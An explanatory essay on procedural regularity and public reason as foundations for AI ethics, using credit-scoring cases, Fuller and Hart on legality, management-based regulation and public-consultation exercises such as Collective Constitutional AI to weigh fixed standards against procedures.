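# Procedural regularity and public reason as a basis for AI ethics across societies

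## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Procedural regularity and public reason are two demands that some writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) make of organisations that build or use AI systems. Procedural regularity means that an organisation announces the rules it decides by and applies them consistently. Public reason means that it can justify those rules and decisions on grounds that all reasonable people could share, despite their deeper disagreements. In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) proposed basing the practical work of AI ethics on these two ideas. They wanted to move away from "the paternalistic imposition of inflexible standards that ignore context" and towards an approach that companies could adapt and share across societies.

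In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of rural Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and a credit company, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, when he asked why, the company first replied that it did not need to justify its decision, and then that it had relied on a score from an outside scoring service. The man had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked into his income. The service based the score on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It awarded points according to the share of people in each group with poor credit records, so men got fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, and the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

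To settle the dispute, the man might want proof that his score was calculated the same way as everyone else's and that no clerk had lowered it. Even with that proof, he might object that his native language is no reason to refuse him credit. The company held that no outside body should define its credit criteria and, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, defended its procedure on economic grounds.

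In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination and ordered the company to stop or face a €100,000 fine. Separately, the country's Data Protection Ombudsman told the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a person who had complained, as the European Data Protection Board reported in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. But a statute that lists forbidden grounds leaves open many of the choices in a scoring system, such as how far back to look for missed payments or how many good customers a lender may turn away to avoid one bad one.

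In this debate, the credit company is called the decision-maker and the man the decision-subject. A decision-maker is accountable if it has a duty to justify its conduct to someone who can impose a consequence when the justification is inadequate. By that definition, Svea Ekonomi's first reply was a refusal to be accountable, and the tribunal made the company accountable by fining it. But the definition doesn't specify which justifications are adequate, and a lender and an applicant may judge that by quite different standards.

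### Too flexible or too strict

Governments, companies and professional bodies have mostly tried to supply the missing standards by publishing principles. By 2020, AlgorithmWatch's inventory held more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Morley and colleagues summarise their content under five headings: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which covers intelligibility and accountability. Few people would disagree with these principles, but a developer who reads that a credit model should be just still doesn't know whether the model may use an applicant's postcode.

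Morley and colleagues accept this vagueness. They compare the principles to a constitution, which nobody faults for failing to regulate medical appliances. They see the problem in what they call translational tools, meaning the checklists, metrics, software libraries and methods that are supposed to turn an ethical principle into design work. In an earlier review, several of the same authors sorted the existing tools by principle and by stage of development. They found many, but judged the vast majority hard to use and found little evidence that any made AI systems easier to govern.

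Morley and colleagues argued that almost every tool is either too flexible or too strict. Suppose a lender uses a software library that offers a dozen measures of fairness. It can run them all, report the one that its model passes, and advertise the model as fair. This is ethics washing, which means appearing to do ethical work in order to avoid changing conduct or to delay regulation. A tool that leaves every interpretation to its user does little to prevent it. Now suppose a standard forbids any model to use a person's age. That might suit lending, but a hospital needs the patient's age to estimate the risk of an operation. A strict tool assumes that people agree on how to interpret a principle, and often they don't. Morley and colleagues add that what people find acceptable may differ between Europe and Asia, and may change over time.

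Some of their complaints are unrelated to strictness. Many tools can detect bias in a dataset but give little help in removing it. Developers tend to treat a tool as a one-time test that they can forget after passing, so a company can write ethics into its business case and then remove it in the code before launch. No one has tested the tools themselves, though they set standards for AI systems.

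### Procedural regularity

The first half of the proposed remedy, procedural regularity, comes from a group of computer scientists and lawyers. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) define it as making decisions under an announced set of rules, consistently applied in each case. It assures the person affected by a decision that the decision-maker applied the same procedure to her as to everyone else, and that nobody designed the procedure to disadvantage her in particular. They trace the idea to the American constitutional principle of due process, under which rules must be general and not made for individual cases.

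A tax authority could apply one rule to every taxpayer in the country and still single out one household, for example if its software for choosing audits gave extra weight to filers with a certain postcode, gender and birth month. The second assurance, which is easy to overlook, guards against this. Kroll and colleagues require the decision-maker to fix the whole policy, and record it reliably, before it knows who the decision-subjects will be. Anyone with the policy and the inputs should be able to reproduce each decision. Where the policy calls for a random choice, no interested party may control the draw.

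A rule can count as "announced" without being published in full. A tax authority that listed its warning signs would teach evaders to avoid them. Kroll and colleagues accept such partial secrecy as long as overseers can verify that there was a rule and that the authority followed it, and they propose cryptographic techniques for doing this. They also make clear that regularity does not guarantee that the rule is good policy.

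### Public reason and discourse ethics

The second idea, public reason, comes from political philosophy and concerns whether a rule is good policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason* describes it as requiring that the rules of common life be "justifiable or acceptable to all those persons" over whom the rules are supposed to have authority. John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Gerald Gaus did the most to shape its modern form. Nearly all its defenders start from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the view that people disagree lastingly about values, religion and some matters of knowledge, and would do so even if nobody were prejudiced, selfish or irrational.

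The standard requires less than consent, since an applicant can be furious about a refusal and still be unable to deny that the ground for it was fair. But it requires more than truth, so even a true reason may fail it. Suppose a lender refuses to finance a wine shop because the faith of the lender's founder forbids alcohol. Even if the founder is right about God's will, a shopkeeper of another faith, or of none, has no reason to accept a refusal on that basis. If the reason is instead that she has missed four payments this year, she can check it, dispute it and see its bearing on a loan, whatever else she believes.

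Two features of public reason complicate its use on AI. Rawls applied it to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as voting rules, basic liberties and the distribution of income, and did not require it for ordinary legislation. Applying it to a private company's software extends the idea, which some philosophers welcome and others would resist. Rawls also restricted who counts as reasonable. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the basic requirement is that a reasonable doctrine accept constitutional democracy, which is a substantial condition for an idea meant to work across societies.

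Morley and colleagues say in a footnote to the preprint that their scheme rests on Habermas's discourse ethics, which is closely related to Rawls's idea of public reason. Habermas held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. He thought only an inclusive discussion among equals could establish this. A company lawyer following Rawls could work out alone which reasons a reasonable customer would accept, whereas discourse ethics emphasizes argument with other people and so pushes a company to talk to its customers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that Habermas ties public reason to a contested theory of truth and rationality, when public reason was meant to let people justify rules to one another without first settling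 such theories.

### The three commitments

From these materials Morley and colleagues draw three commitments for a company that produces AI systems:

1. It justifies every design decision by a set of common principles. It agrees these principles in an inclusive discussion with all the individuals, groups and environmental representatives whom its products are likely to affect, directly or indirectly, and reviews them periodically, for example once a year.
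2. It follows a set and repeatable procedure to define each principle and translate it into technical standards, so as to reach an acceptable level of ethical justifiability and environmental sustainability in the specific context.
3. It ensures appropriate oversight at three stages, which they call validation, verification and evaluation.

For a lender, the first commitment means talking to borrowers before building the model, including the kind of people it is likely to refuse. The second means following the same steps for every product: defining what justice requires in that case, choosing a way to measure it, setting a threshold, and recording the reasons. A mortgage model and a model for small online purchases may have different thresholds. Morley and colleagues accept this and point to privacy engineering, where engineers follow a systematic process towards an acceptable level of protection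 without assuming that every system will reach it in the same way.

Each stage in the third commitment checks something different. Validation checks whether the company is building the right system. A lender, for example, would ask whether it should score people with no credit history by the habits of their neighbours at all. Verification checks whether the company is building the system in the right way, for example whether the code follows the specification and the training data suit the purpose. Evaluation takes place after launch and checks whether the system still works as it should or needs revision. Morley and colleagues treat these three stages as the minimum, because a single check at the start can't detect changes that occur in use.

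The wording defines "acceptable" only by context, and no lender could assemble "all" the people affected, directly or indirectly. Morley and colleagues concede that a company running the whole process alone could also use it for ethics washing. They therefore propose Ethics as a Service, the scheme that gives their paper its title, in which an independent board shares the work with the company.

### Why each idea needs the other

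The Svea Ekonomi case shows that regularity alone does not make a decision fair. Nothing in AlgorithmWatch's account suggests that anyone singled the man out; the system gave points by group, and another Finnish-speaking man of his age from the same district would presumably have fared no better. The company did fall short on announcing its rule, but publishing the full table of points on its website would have fixed that fault without making the refusal any less unfair. The law professor Pauline Kim made a related point in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), her reply to Kroll and colleagues. She argued that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code.

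Reasons without procedural regularity fail differently, as an Austrian case shows most clearly. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information that included a score showing very good credit standing. The Viennese court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false. The stated grounds, however reasonable, can't have produced the refusal. The case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

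Both faults can occur in one company. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that staff could override the scoring model until 2018, with no written policy on when to do so and no practice of recording overrides, and that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. It also alleges that staff who refused a loan chose a reason from a drop-down menu even when the real reason wasn't listed. Until September 2017, according to the same document, the model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations and no court ruled on them. If the allegations are accurate, better reasons for using the college variable would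 not have helped an applicant whose underwriter ignored the model, and following the model strictly would have applied the college penalty more evenly.

There is some reason to put regularity first. In a 2016 summary of their work, Kroll and colleagues called it "fruitless" to ask whether a system is fair without a notion of procedural regularity. If a lender's staff depart from its lending rule at will, people debating the rule's merits may be debating something that didn't decide anybody's loan.

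Morley and colleagues offered the combination as a hypothesis, based mainly on an analogy with medical ethics and research ethics. They argued that because these fields have long combined law, policy and procedure with discussion of the particular case, and have found a workable balance between strictness and flexibility, it "seems reasonable to hypothesise" that AI ethics could do the same. They wrote that it was "yet to be seen" whether the scheme worked in practice. A partial pilot was under way at Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with AI start-ups. Morley and colleagues disclosed in the preprint that three of the six authors worked there at the time of writing and that a fourth, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, chaired its ethics board.

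## When a procedure should replace a fixed standard

A regulator or company that takes up the proposal of Morley and colleagues must first decide how much to leave to a procedure. A fixed requirement states in advance what an organisation must do, must not do or must achieve, while a procedure sets out how the organisation should reach a decision but not what to decide. Finnish lenders face a mixture of the two, since the law fixes the forbidden grounds and leaves much of the rest to them. The choice has to be made for every requirement in an AI system, and the answer may differ between requirements.

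### Context, change and disagreement

Much of the case for procedure is that the right requirement depends on context. This argument applies mainly to broad rules, and it weakens as the use a rule covers gets narrower. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, consider a rule that bans developers from using any racial variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from data that correlate with race, such as postcodes, and such a blunt rule can stop developers from finding and correcting the bias. Coglianese and Crum add that AI is too varied for any regulator to write one design standard for all of it. But they think it reasonable to expect AI-assisted brakes in a car to pass the same test as any other brakes.

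A rule about how to build a model may also go out of date quickly, because developers reconfigure their models and train them on new data. A rule about what may happen to people lasts longer. For example, a ban on refusing credit because of an applicant's language applies whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. Change over time is therefore a good reason to leave technical methods out of a fixed standard, but a poor reason to leave out results.

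The argument from lasting disagreement is the closest to public reason. If reasonable people differ about what justice requires, whoever writes a fixed standard imposes one reading of it on everyone else, whereas a fair procedure may lead people to accept a decision they would have made differently. The disagreement is mostly about what fairness means in a given case. Naudts and Vedder, in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a mapping of AI policy documents for the Council of Europe, in which justice and fairness were among the notions that varied least between regions and cultures. But people who disagree about fair lending will probably also disagree about whom a lender should consult and how much agreement is enough, so a procedure shifts some of the dispute to those questions without ending it. And where nearly everyone rejects a practice, even if for different reasons, a fixed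 ban imposes very little on anyone.

Morley and colleagues also compare fairness to speed, arguing that one algorithm can be fairer than another but that it makes no sense to call an algorithm fair in absolute terms. Even if they are right, this doesn't rule out fixed limits, since roads have speed limits even though speed is a matter of degree.

### Certainty, protection and enforcement

Fixed standards can provide certainty. A lender that knows the forbidden grounds can design its model around them, and an applicant can tell whether she has a complaint. How much certainty they get depends on the wording. The European Union's AI Act requires the training data of certain systems to have "appropriate statistical properties", but developers must work out which properties those are. Certainty also has a drawback, which Naudts and Vedder illustrate with a system that automatically fines speeding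 drivers. The system treats politicians and ordinary citizens alike, but it also fines someone rushing to a hospital.

Protecting weaker parties is a better reason for fixing a standard. In a discussion about acceptable lending, the lender has lawyers, data and time, and a refused applicant usually has none of these. With a legal right, the applicant does not have to win that discussion. The Finnish man needed to show only that his language had counted against him. Powerful companies can also lobby for weak laws, but a procedure gives them further chances because they can press for concessions each time somebody applies it. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* summarises a Harvard conference on environmental management at which one participant suggested that industry pressure had weakened even government schemes of this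 kind while officials were implementing them.

Fixed standards are also usually easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a model uses a forbidden variable much more easily than judge whether a company thought hard enough about the alternatives. Massachusetts, for example, requires some factories to show "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, and two inspectors could easily disagree about what counts as such an effort. But a rule that is easy to enforce may achieve little. A lender that deletes postcodes from its data will pass the inspection even if its model can reconstruct them from shopping habits.

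### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

These arguments leave open what a good procedure contributes to the decision it produces. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice that are relevant to this question.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. People know beforehand that equal slices are fair, and they can ensure this result by having whoever cuts the cake take the last slice. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. It also has an independent standard, that the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but a court that follows every rule of evidence may still convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for the result. If people freely place a series of fair bets without cheating, the final distribution of money is fair whatever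 it turns out to be. Rawls added that people must actually carry out the procedure, so a distribution is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it.

Parts of an AI ethics procedure fit the models of perfect and pure procedural justice. Checking that a lender used its announced formula to calculate a score is close to perfect procedural justice, because anyone with the formula and the inputs can repeat the calculation. If a tax authority has a hundred equally suspicious returns and can audit only ten, a fair lottery is pure procedural justice, because none of the filers has a better claim than the others to avoid an audit.

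Most of the questions the procedure has to settle look like those in a criminal trial, where people can judge the outcome separately from the procedure. People have views about whom a lender should refuse and which patients a hospital should treat first before the procedure begins. A lender could follow every step and still turn away people who would have repaid. Morley and colleagues seem to accept this, since they want auditors to check whether the company followed the process and, separately, whether the final output is ethically justifiable.

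An actual consultation is an imperfect procedure, even on Habermas's theory. He holds that there is no further standard beyond what everyone concerned could accept in free discussion, so a follower of his might call consultation a pure procedure. But a company that holds four workshops with customers at best approximates that discussion, and may reach a result that the full discussion would have rejected. The company can cite the steps it followed as evidence that its decision is fair, but it still has to answer complaints about the decision itself. Critics call it "procedural fetishism" when people forget this.

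AI makes the point more pressing because it meets some procedural demands so easily. Naudts and Vedder describe three ways a decision can be arbitrary: nobody could predict it, no prior rule constrained it, or it lacks a rational ground. Software applies its rules uniformly, and data analysis can find a correlation that makes almost any attribute look relevant. A hiring system could therefore avoid all three faults and still put people from a marginalised group at a large disadvantage.

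### Fuller and Hart on following announced rules

If following the steps doesn't guarantee a fair result, it may still have some moral worth of its own. Two legal philosophers, Lon Fuller of Harvard and H. L. A. Hart of Oxford, argued about this in the 1960s. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller told the story of a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. From the failures Fuller derived eight principles of legality:

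1. There are general rules, and officials do not decide each case afresh.
2. The government makes the rules public.
3. The rules mostly apply to future conduct and not to the past.
4. People can understand them.
5. They do not contradict one another.
6. People are able to obey them.
7. They do not change too often.
8. Officials act in accordance with the rules as announced.

Procedural regularity, as Kroll and colleagues define it, draws mainly on Fuller's demands that rules be general, that they be announced and that officials follow them. Fuller held that his principles have moral worth and called them the inner morality of law. A government that announces rules in effect promises to judge citizens by those rules and no others, which lets people plan their lives. A government that ignores its own rules treats its citizens as objects to push around rather than as responsible agents.

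Hart had already discussed an earlier version of this idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He granted that governing by rules involves such principles, but observed that they are "compatible with very great iniquity". A legislature can write a cruel law that is clear, public, stable and faithfully applied. In his 1965 *Harvard Law Review* review of Fuller's book, he added that the eight principles are principles of effective work, which any purposeful activity has. A skilled poisoner, for example, avoids poisons that make the victim vomit, but we should not call such principles the morality of poisoning.

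Fuller had two replies. In the 1964 book he asked for real examples of regimes that respected legality but were brutally indifferent to justice. He thought evil governments tend to break the principles, and he pointed to South Africa's racial laws, which depended on classifications that officials could not define clearly. In the revised edition of 1969 he answered the charge that he had described mere efficiency by distinguishing law from managerial direction, in which a superior gives subordinates orders that serve the superior's own purposes. Law, he argued, gives citizens a framework for pursuing their own affairs, and it works only if the government also meets its own obligations.

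Hart's objection applies to the Finnish scoring system, which could have satisfied all eight principles and still treated the applicant unfairly. Fuller's claim still holds in a more limited form. Announcing a rule respects an applicant as a planner of her own life if she can act on the rule, for instance by paying her bills on time. It does much less to respect her in this way if the rule concerns her age or birthplace, or if the authority has good reason to keep the rule secret. Fuller also contrasts law with management, and a company that can rewrite its AI policy whenever it likes is closer to a manager giving orders than to a government bound by law. Such a company deserves the moral credit Fuller gives to law only if it binds itself.

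### Regulation that requires planning

Regulators have tried something like an ethics procedure in other fields. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three points at which a regulator can intervene in a company's work. It can prescribe a technology or method, set a result, or require the company to plan, an approach they call management-based regulation. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards in their production, find the points where they could control each one, set their own limits at those points, and then monitor them, keep records and correct problems. These steps closely resemble those Morley and colleagues propose for turning a principle into a technical standard.

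Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring a procedure makes most sense when the regulator can't cheaply measure the harm and companies differ so much, or change so fast, that no single method suits them all. The regulator can instead set a target if it can measure the harm, or prescribe a method if the companies are similar.

Coglianese and Lazer also explain why companies might not plan honestly. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator will make companies carry out whatever their plans uncover, and the company sees a further 10 per cent chance of finding a change that helps only the public and costs the company $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, so the company is better off not planning.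 A lender considering whether to audit its model for bias is in a similar position, since the audit may reveal a disparity that is expensive to remove. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators will usually have to require both planning and follow-through, and will need the means to check both.

There is some evidence that required planning works. The Massachusetts programme requires factories to write plans but not to carry them out, and in a study cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80 per cent of the surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of their projects. Fourteen American states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants subject to these rules with changes elsewhere. The regulated plants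 had larger decreases in the total pounds of toxic chemicals released and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. In a related book chapter, which Coglianese and Nash summarise, Bennear put the decrease at nearly 60,000 pounds more than at comparable plants.

The comparison is much better than a simple before-and-after count, but it has limits. States chose whether to adopt the rules, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Total pounds count a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a deadly one. The release figures come from the plants' own reports to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, points out that reported releases could rise or fall depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

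Other results at the Harvard conference were weaker. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those that had adopted environmental management systems because customers demanded it reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than those without such systems, but not in other respects. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme and cut their pollution, but many of the cuts came before the programme began. Water quality in the Charles River in Boston improved markedly under a programme of this type, but the researchers gave much of the credit to inspections and enforcement. Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese left open whether the "marginal and at times only potential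 gains" of flexible rules justify wider use.

Food safety shows what goes wrong when regulators can't judge companies' plans. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the inspections the production line chosen for inspection wasn't running, so inspectors could check only the paperwork. Three years into the scheme, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it would take up to five more years to review all the plans. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, able to confirm that a company followed its procedure but without the expertise to judge the procedure.

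### Applying the approach to AI

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is unusually well suited to management-based regulation because its uses are varied and change quickly, and its harms range from road deaths to racist text. Under this kind of regulation, a company would document what its system is for, list the ways it could fail, test it, monitor it in use and revise the plan. It might also have to open its records to regulators or outside auditors. They want regulators to think of this approach as a leash held by an attentive person rather than a guardrail that nobody needs to watch. One of their examples is a fatal collision in Arizona in 2018, in which a self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her but failed to settle on what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

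The evidence cited for this approach comes from other fields, including Bennear's study and a study of juice safety rules. It applies less well to ethics than to accidents. A factory that uses less of a toxic chemical often saves money on materials, so its interests partly match the public's. But a lender that stops using a variable that predicts default may lose money. An inspector can also weigh chemicals or count illnesses, but has no comparable way to measure whether a refused applicant received an acceptable reason. According to Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, companies in this position need the closest supervision. Coglianese and Crum warn that without it companies may just "go through the motions", and the same risk applies to the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves.

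### A test for what should stay fixed

A regulator or company can sort its requirements by asking these questions about each one, in this order:

1. Could the people affected reasonably accept the practice in any of the settings that the rule would cover? If not, prohibit it. Scoring loan applicants by mother tongue fails this test, although an employer hiring a translator may obviously ask about language, so the ban should name the setting.
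2. Would a mistake do grave or irreversible harm, or fall on people who couldn't discover or contest it? If so, set a minimum standard that no consultation or internal review can lower.
3. Can an outsider measure the result at reasonable cost? If so, fix the result and let the organisation choose the means, as with car brakes.
4. Does one known safeguard work in almost every case? If so, require it. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm himself.
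5. Can someone with the power to impose a consequence check both the plan and how the organisation carries it out? If so, leave the remaining choices to a procedure. If not, a crude fixed rule may protect people better than a plan that nobody competent reads.

For a lender, the test would set fixed rules on which grounds for a lending decision are forbidden and on the applicant's right to have wrong data corrected. A procedure would settle matters such as how far back to count missed payments, provided that an overseer can examine the reasoning.

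European legislators set fixed prohibitions for some uses of AI and procedures for others. Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, while permitted but risky systems require a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but allows exceptions for a few listed purposes if a court or independent authority approves.

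Coglianese and Crum reject fixed rules as the main way to regulate AI and liken a complete ban on a technology to a roadblock, but they accept targeted rules for well-understood problems. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* raises the opposite worry in reply to former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who had said he would rather have the current companies "define reasonable boundaries". It argues that digital platforms asked for the same freedom for twenty years and that the results include invasions of privacy and the spread of lies. Morley and colleagues oppose inflexible standards, but they too want a way to shut down a system that breaches the agreed principles.

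Philosophers disagree about who may decide which questions to leave to a procedure. In an exchange with Rawls in 1995, Habermas argued that philosophers should describe the procedure of public discussion and leave more of the substantive questions to the citizens who take part. Rawls replied that, except in gambling, whether a procedure is just always depends on whether its likely outcomes are just, so nobody can choose a procedure without some view about results. A follower of Habermas can support a ban on social scoring, but as the outcome of a discussion that citizens may reopen. Rawls wanted a constitution to take basic liberties off the ordinary political agenda, so that the people they protect do not have to argue for them at every vote.

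## Agreeing on principles with the people affected

The proposal's first commitment is to agree on common principles with everyone a company's products are likely to affect. Morley and colleagues want these people to be "real interlocutors", meaning that what they say can change the design. To do this, a lender has to decide whose views to seek, what to ask, how to turn the answers into principles and when to revisit those principles. It can influence the result at each step, intentionally or not.

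### What Habermas asks for and what a company can do

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas calls his test for valid norms the discourse principle. The test relies on a discussion that meets demanding conditions: it excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal chance to speak, and participants mean what they say. Nobody is under pressure of any kind, so only the better argument can move a person to say yes or no.

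No company can meet these conditions. A lender can consult only a sample of the people affected. It also has to launch its product eventually, so a deadline and usually a vote replace unanimous agreement. Borrowers have less time and information than the lender, and those who may need another loan have a reason to be polite. The lender can reduce these problems by paying people for their time, giving them their own adviser and having an outsider run the meetings. Even then, it can honestly claim only that its principles survived the objections of the people it asked. It should therefore record who was missing and which objections were unresolved at the deadline.

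Companies can also give up too much of discourse ethics when they apply it. According to Morley and colleagues, one level of Digital Catapult's ethics framework for start-ups puts discourse ethics into practice. That level is a list of questions for developers, such as whether the company has a way to find out if its product harms anyone's rights. Members of an ethics board help with the answers, but a developer could complete the list without speaking to anyone the product affects.

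### Choosing the participants

It helps to list people by how the system can affect them, whatever their relationship with the company. A lender's list would include accepted and refused applicants, people who never apply because they expect a refusal, relatives who share the debt, and shops that lose a sale. A survey of existing customers would miss most of the people with reason to complain.

The lender can then draw a random sample or reserve seats for particular groups. With a random sample, nobody hand-picks the participants, and the lender can generalise from them to the wider population. But it can easily miss small groups. If 2 per cent of applicants are deaf, a sample of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of including no deaf people. Reserving seats for a disability organisation or a debt-advice charity avoids this and brings in people who already know the subject. But somebody must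 decide which organisations deserve a seat, and a charity's staff may not think like its clients.

It is harder to say whether the people most exposed to harm should have more say. They bear the consequences of a bad rule, and Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they are well placed to recognise harms. But someone would have to measure exposure, and borrowers who pay higher interest because of a lenient rule are affected too. A reasonable compromise is to give exposed groups extra seats in the discussion, weight the final vote by each group's share of the population, and publish how each group voted, so that readers can see, for example, if most borrowers accept a rule that most refused applicants reject.

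Huang and colleagues describe their own trial, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The 1,002 participants were representative of adults in the United States by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because they depended on a survey company's categories. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this screen had produced poor data.

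*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise, for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Both companies had practical reasons for screening participants, but a lender that screened the same way would exclude some of the loan applicants least able to contest a refusal. Huang and colleagues suggest that organisers teach more beforehand in communities with little experience of AI.

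### Framing the question

In Anthropic's trial, the researchers asked participants for general rules about how a chatbot should behave. They supplied 21 examples because participants in pilots without examples were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope. They removed suggestions that training couldn't put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This made sense for an experiment, but a company should keep a log of such suggestions, since some may be reasons to change the product itself.

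People tend to agree too easily on general rules. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), a team based mostly at Google DeepMind, ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents, each speaking for a simulated person, drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Outcomes varied more when agents had to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but a lender that asks borrowers whether lending should be fair will learn equally little. It would learn more by asking how many reliable applicants it may turn away to avoid one default.

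OpenAI asked participants about particular cases. Each person read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each request and explained the rankings. This method can reveal disagreements about cases among people who agree on a general rule. But OpenAI had selected the cases, and it acknowledged that participants judged each one in isolation and did not, for example, weigh access to erotica against children's safety.

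People's explanations for their rankings matter as much as the rankings. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user typed nonsense words and two chatbot responses politely asked for clarification. An annotator preferred the longer response, explaining that the other, which had asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed dismissive. A company that records only votes can easily write down the wrong principle, such as that people like detail.

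### The veil of ignorance

A company can also try to keep self-interest out of the answers. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents, sex or beliefs. The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) and thought people behind the veil might favour principles that help the least well off.

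Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, members of a group gathered wood, some in dense forest and others where trees were sparse. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off members first. Those who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did, and they mentioned fairness more often. They were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position, when self-interest gave them a reason to change it.

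The participants had only two principles to choose from, which may have affected the result. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an older experiment in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree unanimously on one of four principles for distributing income. Most groups chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible.

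Critics also doubt that people can forget who they are. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that a wealthy person behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of wealth, and that someone told to forget her race may also have to forget what racism has done to her. The veil therefore suits questions about how to share a known burden. For example, a lender can ask participants where to set a credit threshold before they learn their own scores. The veil is a poor way to find out what harms a system does, because people need their own experience to answer.

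### Voting or discussion

Voting takes little time and counts everyone equally. Anthropic's trial used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they did not debate the statements. Discussion is closer to what Habermas had in mind, since people can answer an objection or reconsider their views. It also takes longer, and people with status and confidence tend to dominate it. Others may be too polite to object. In *PolicyPad* (2025), experts who worked in groups to draft policies for AI models rarely challenged one another and accepted every policy suggestion the software generated.

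Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to make discussion work on a larger scale with a system called the Habermas Machine. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), they tested it on 5,734 UK residents in 2023. Participants wrote their opinions on a question, one language model drafted statements for the group, and a second predicted which draft the members would endorse. The participants then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

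About 56 per cent preferred the AI-written statements to those of human mediators, a fairly modest margin. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards. It also reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority views extra weight.

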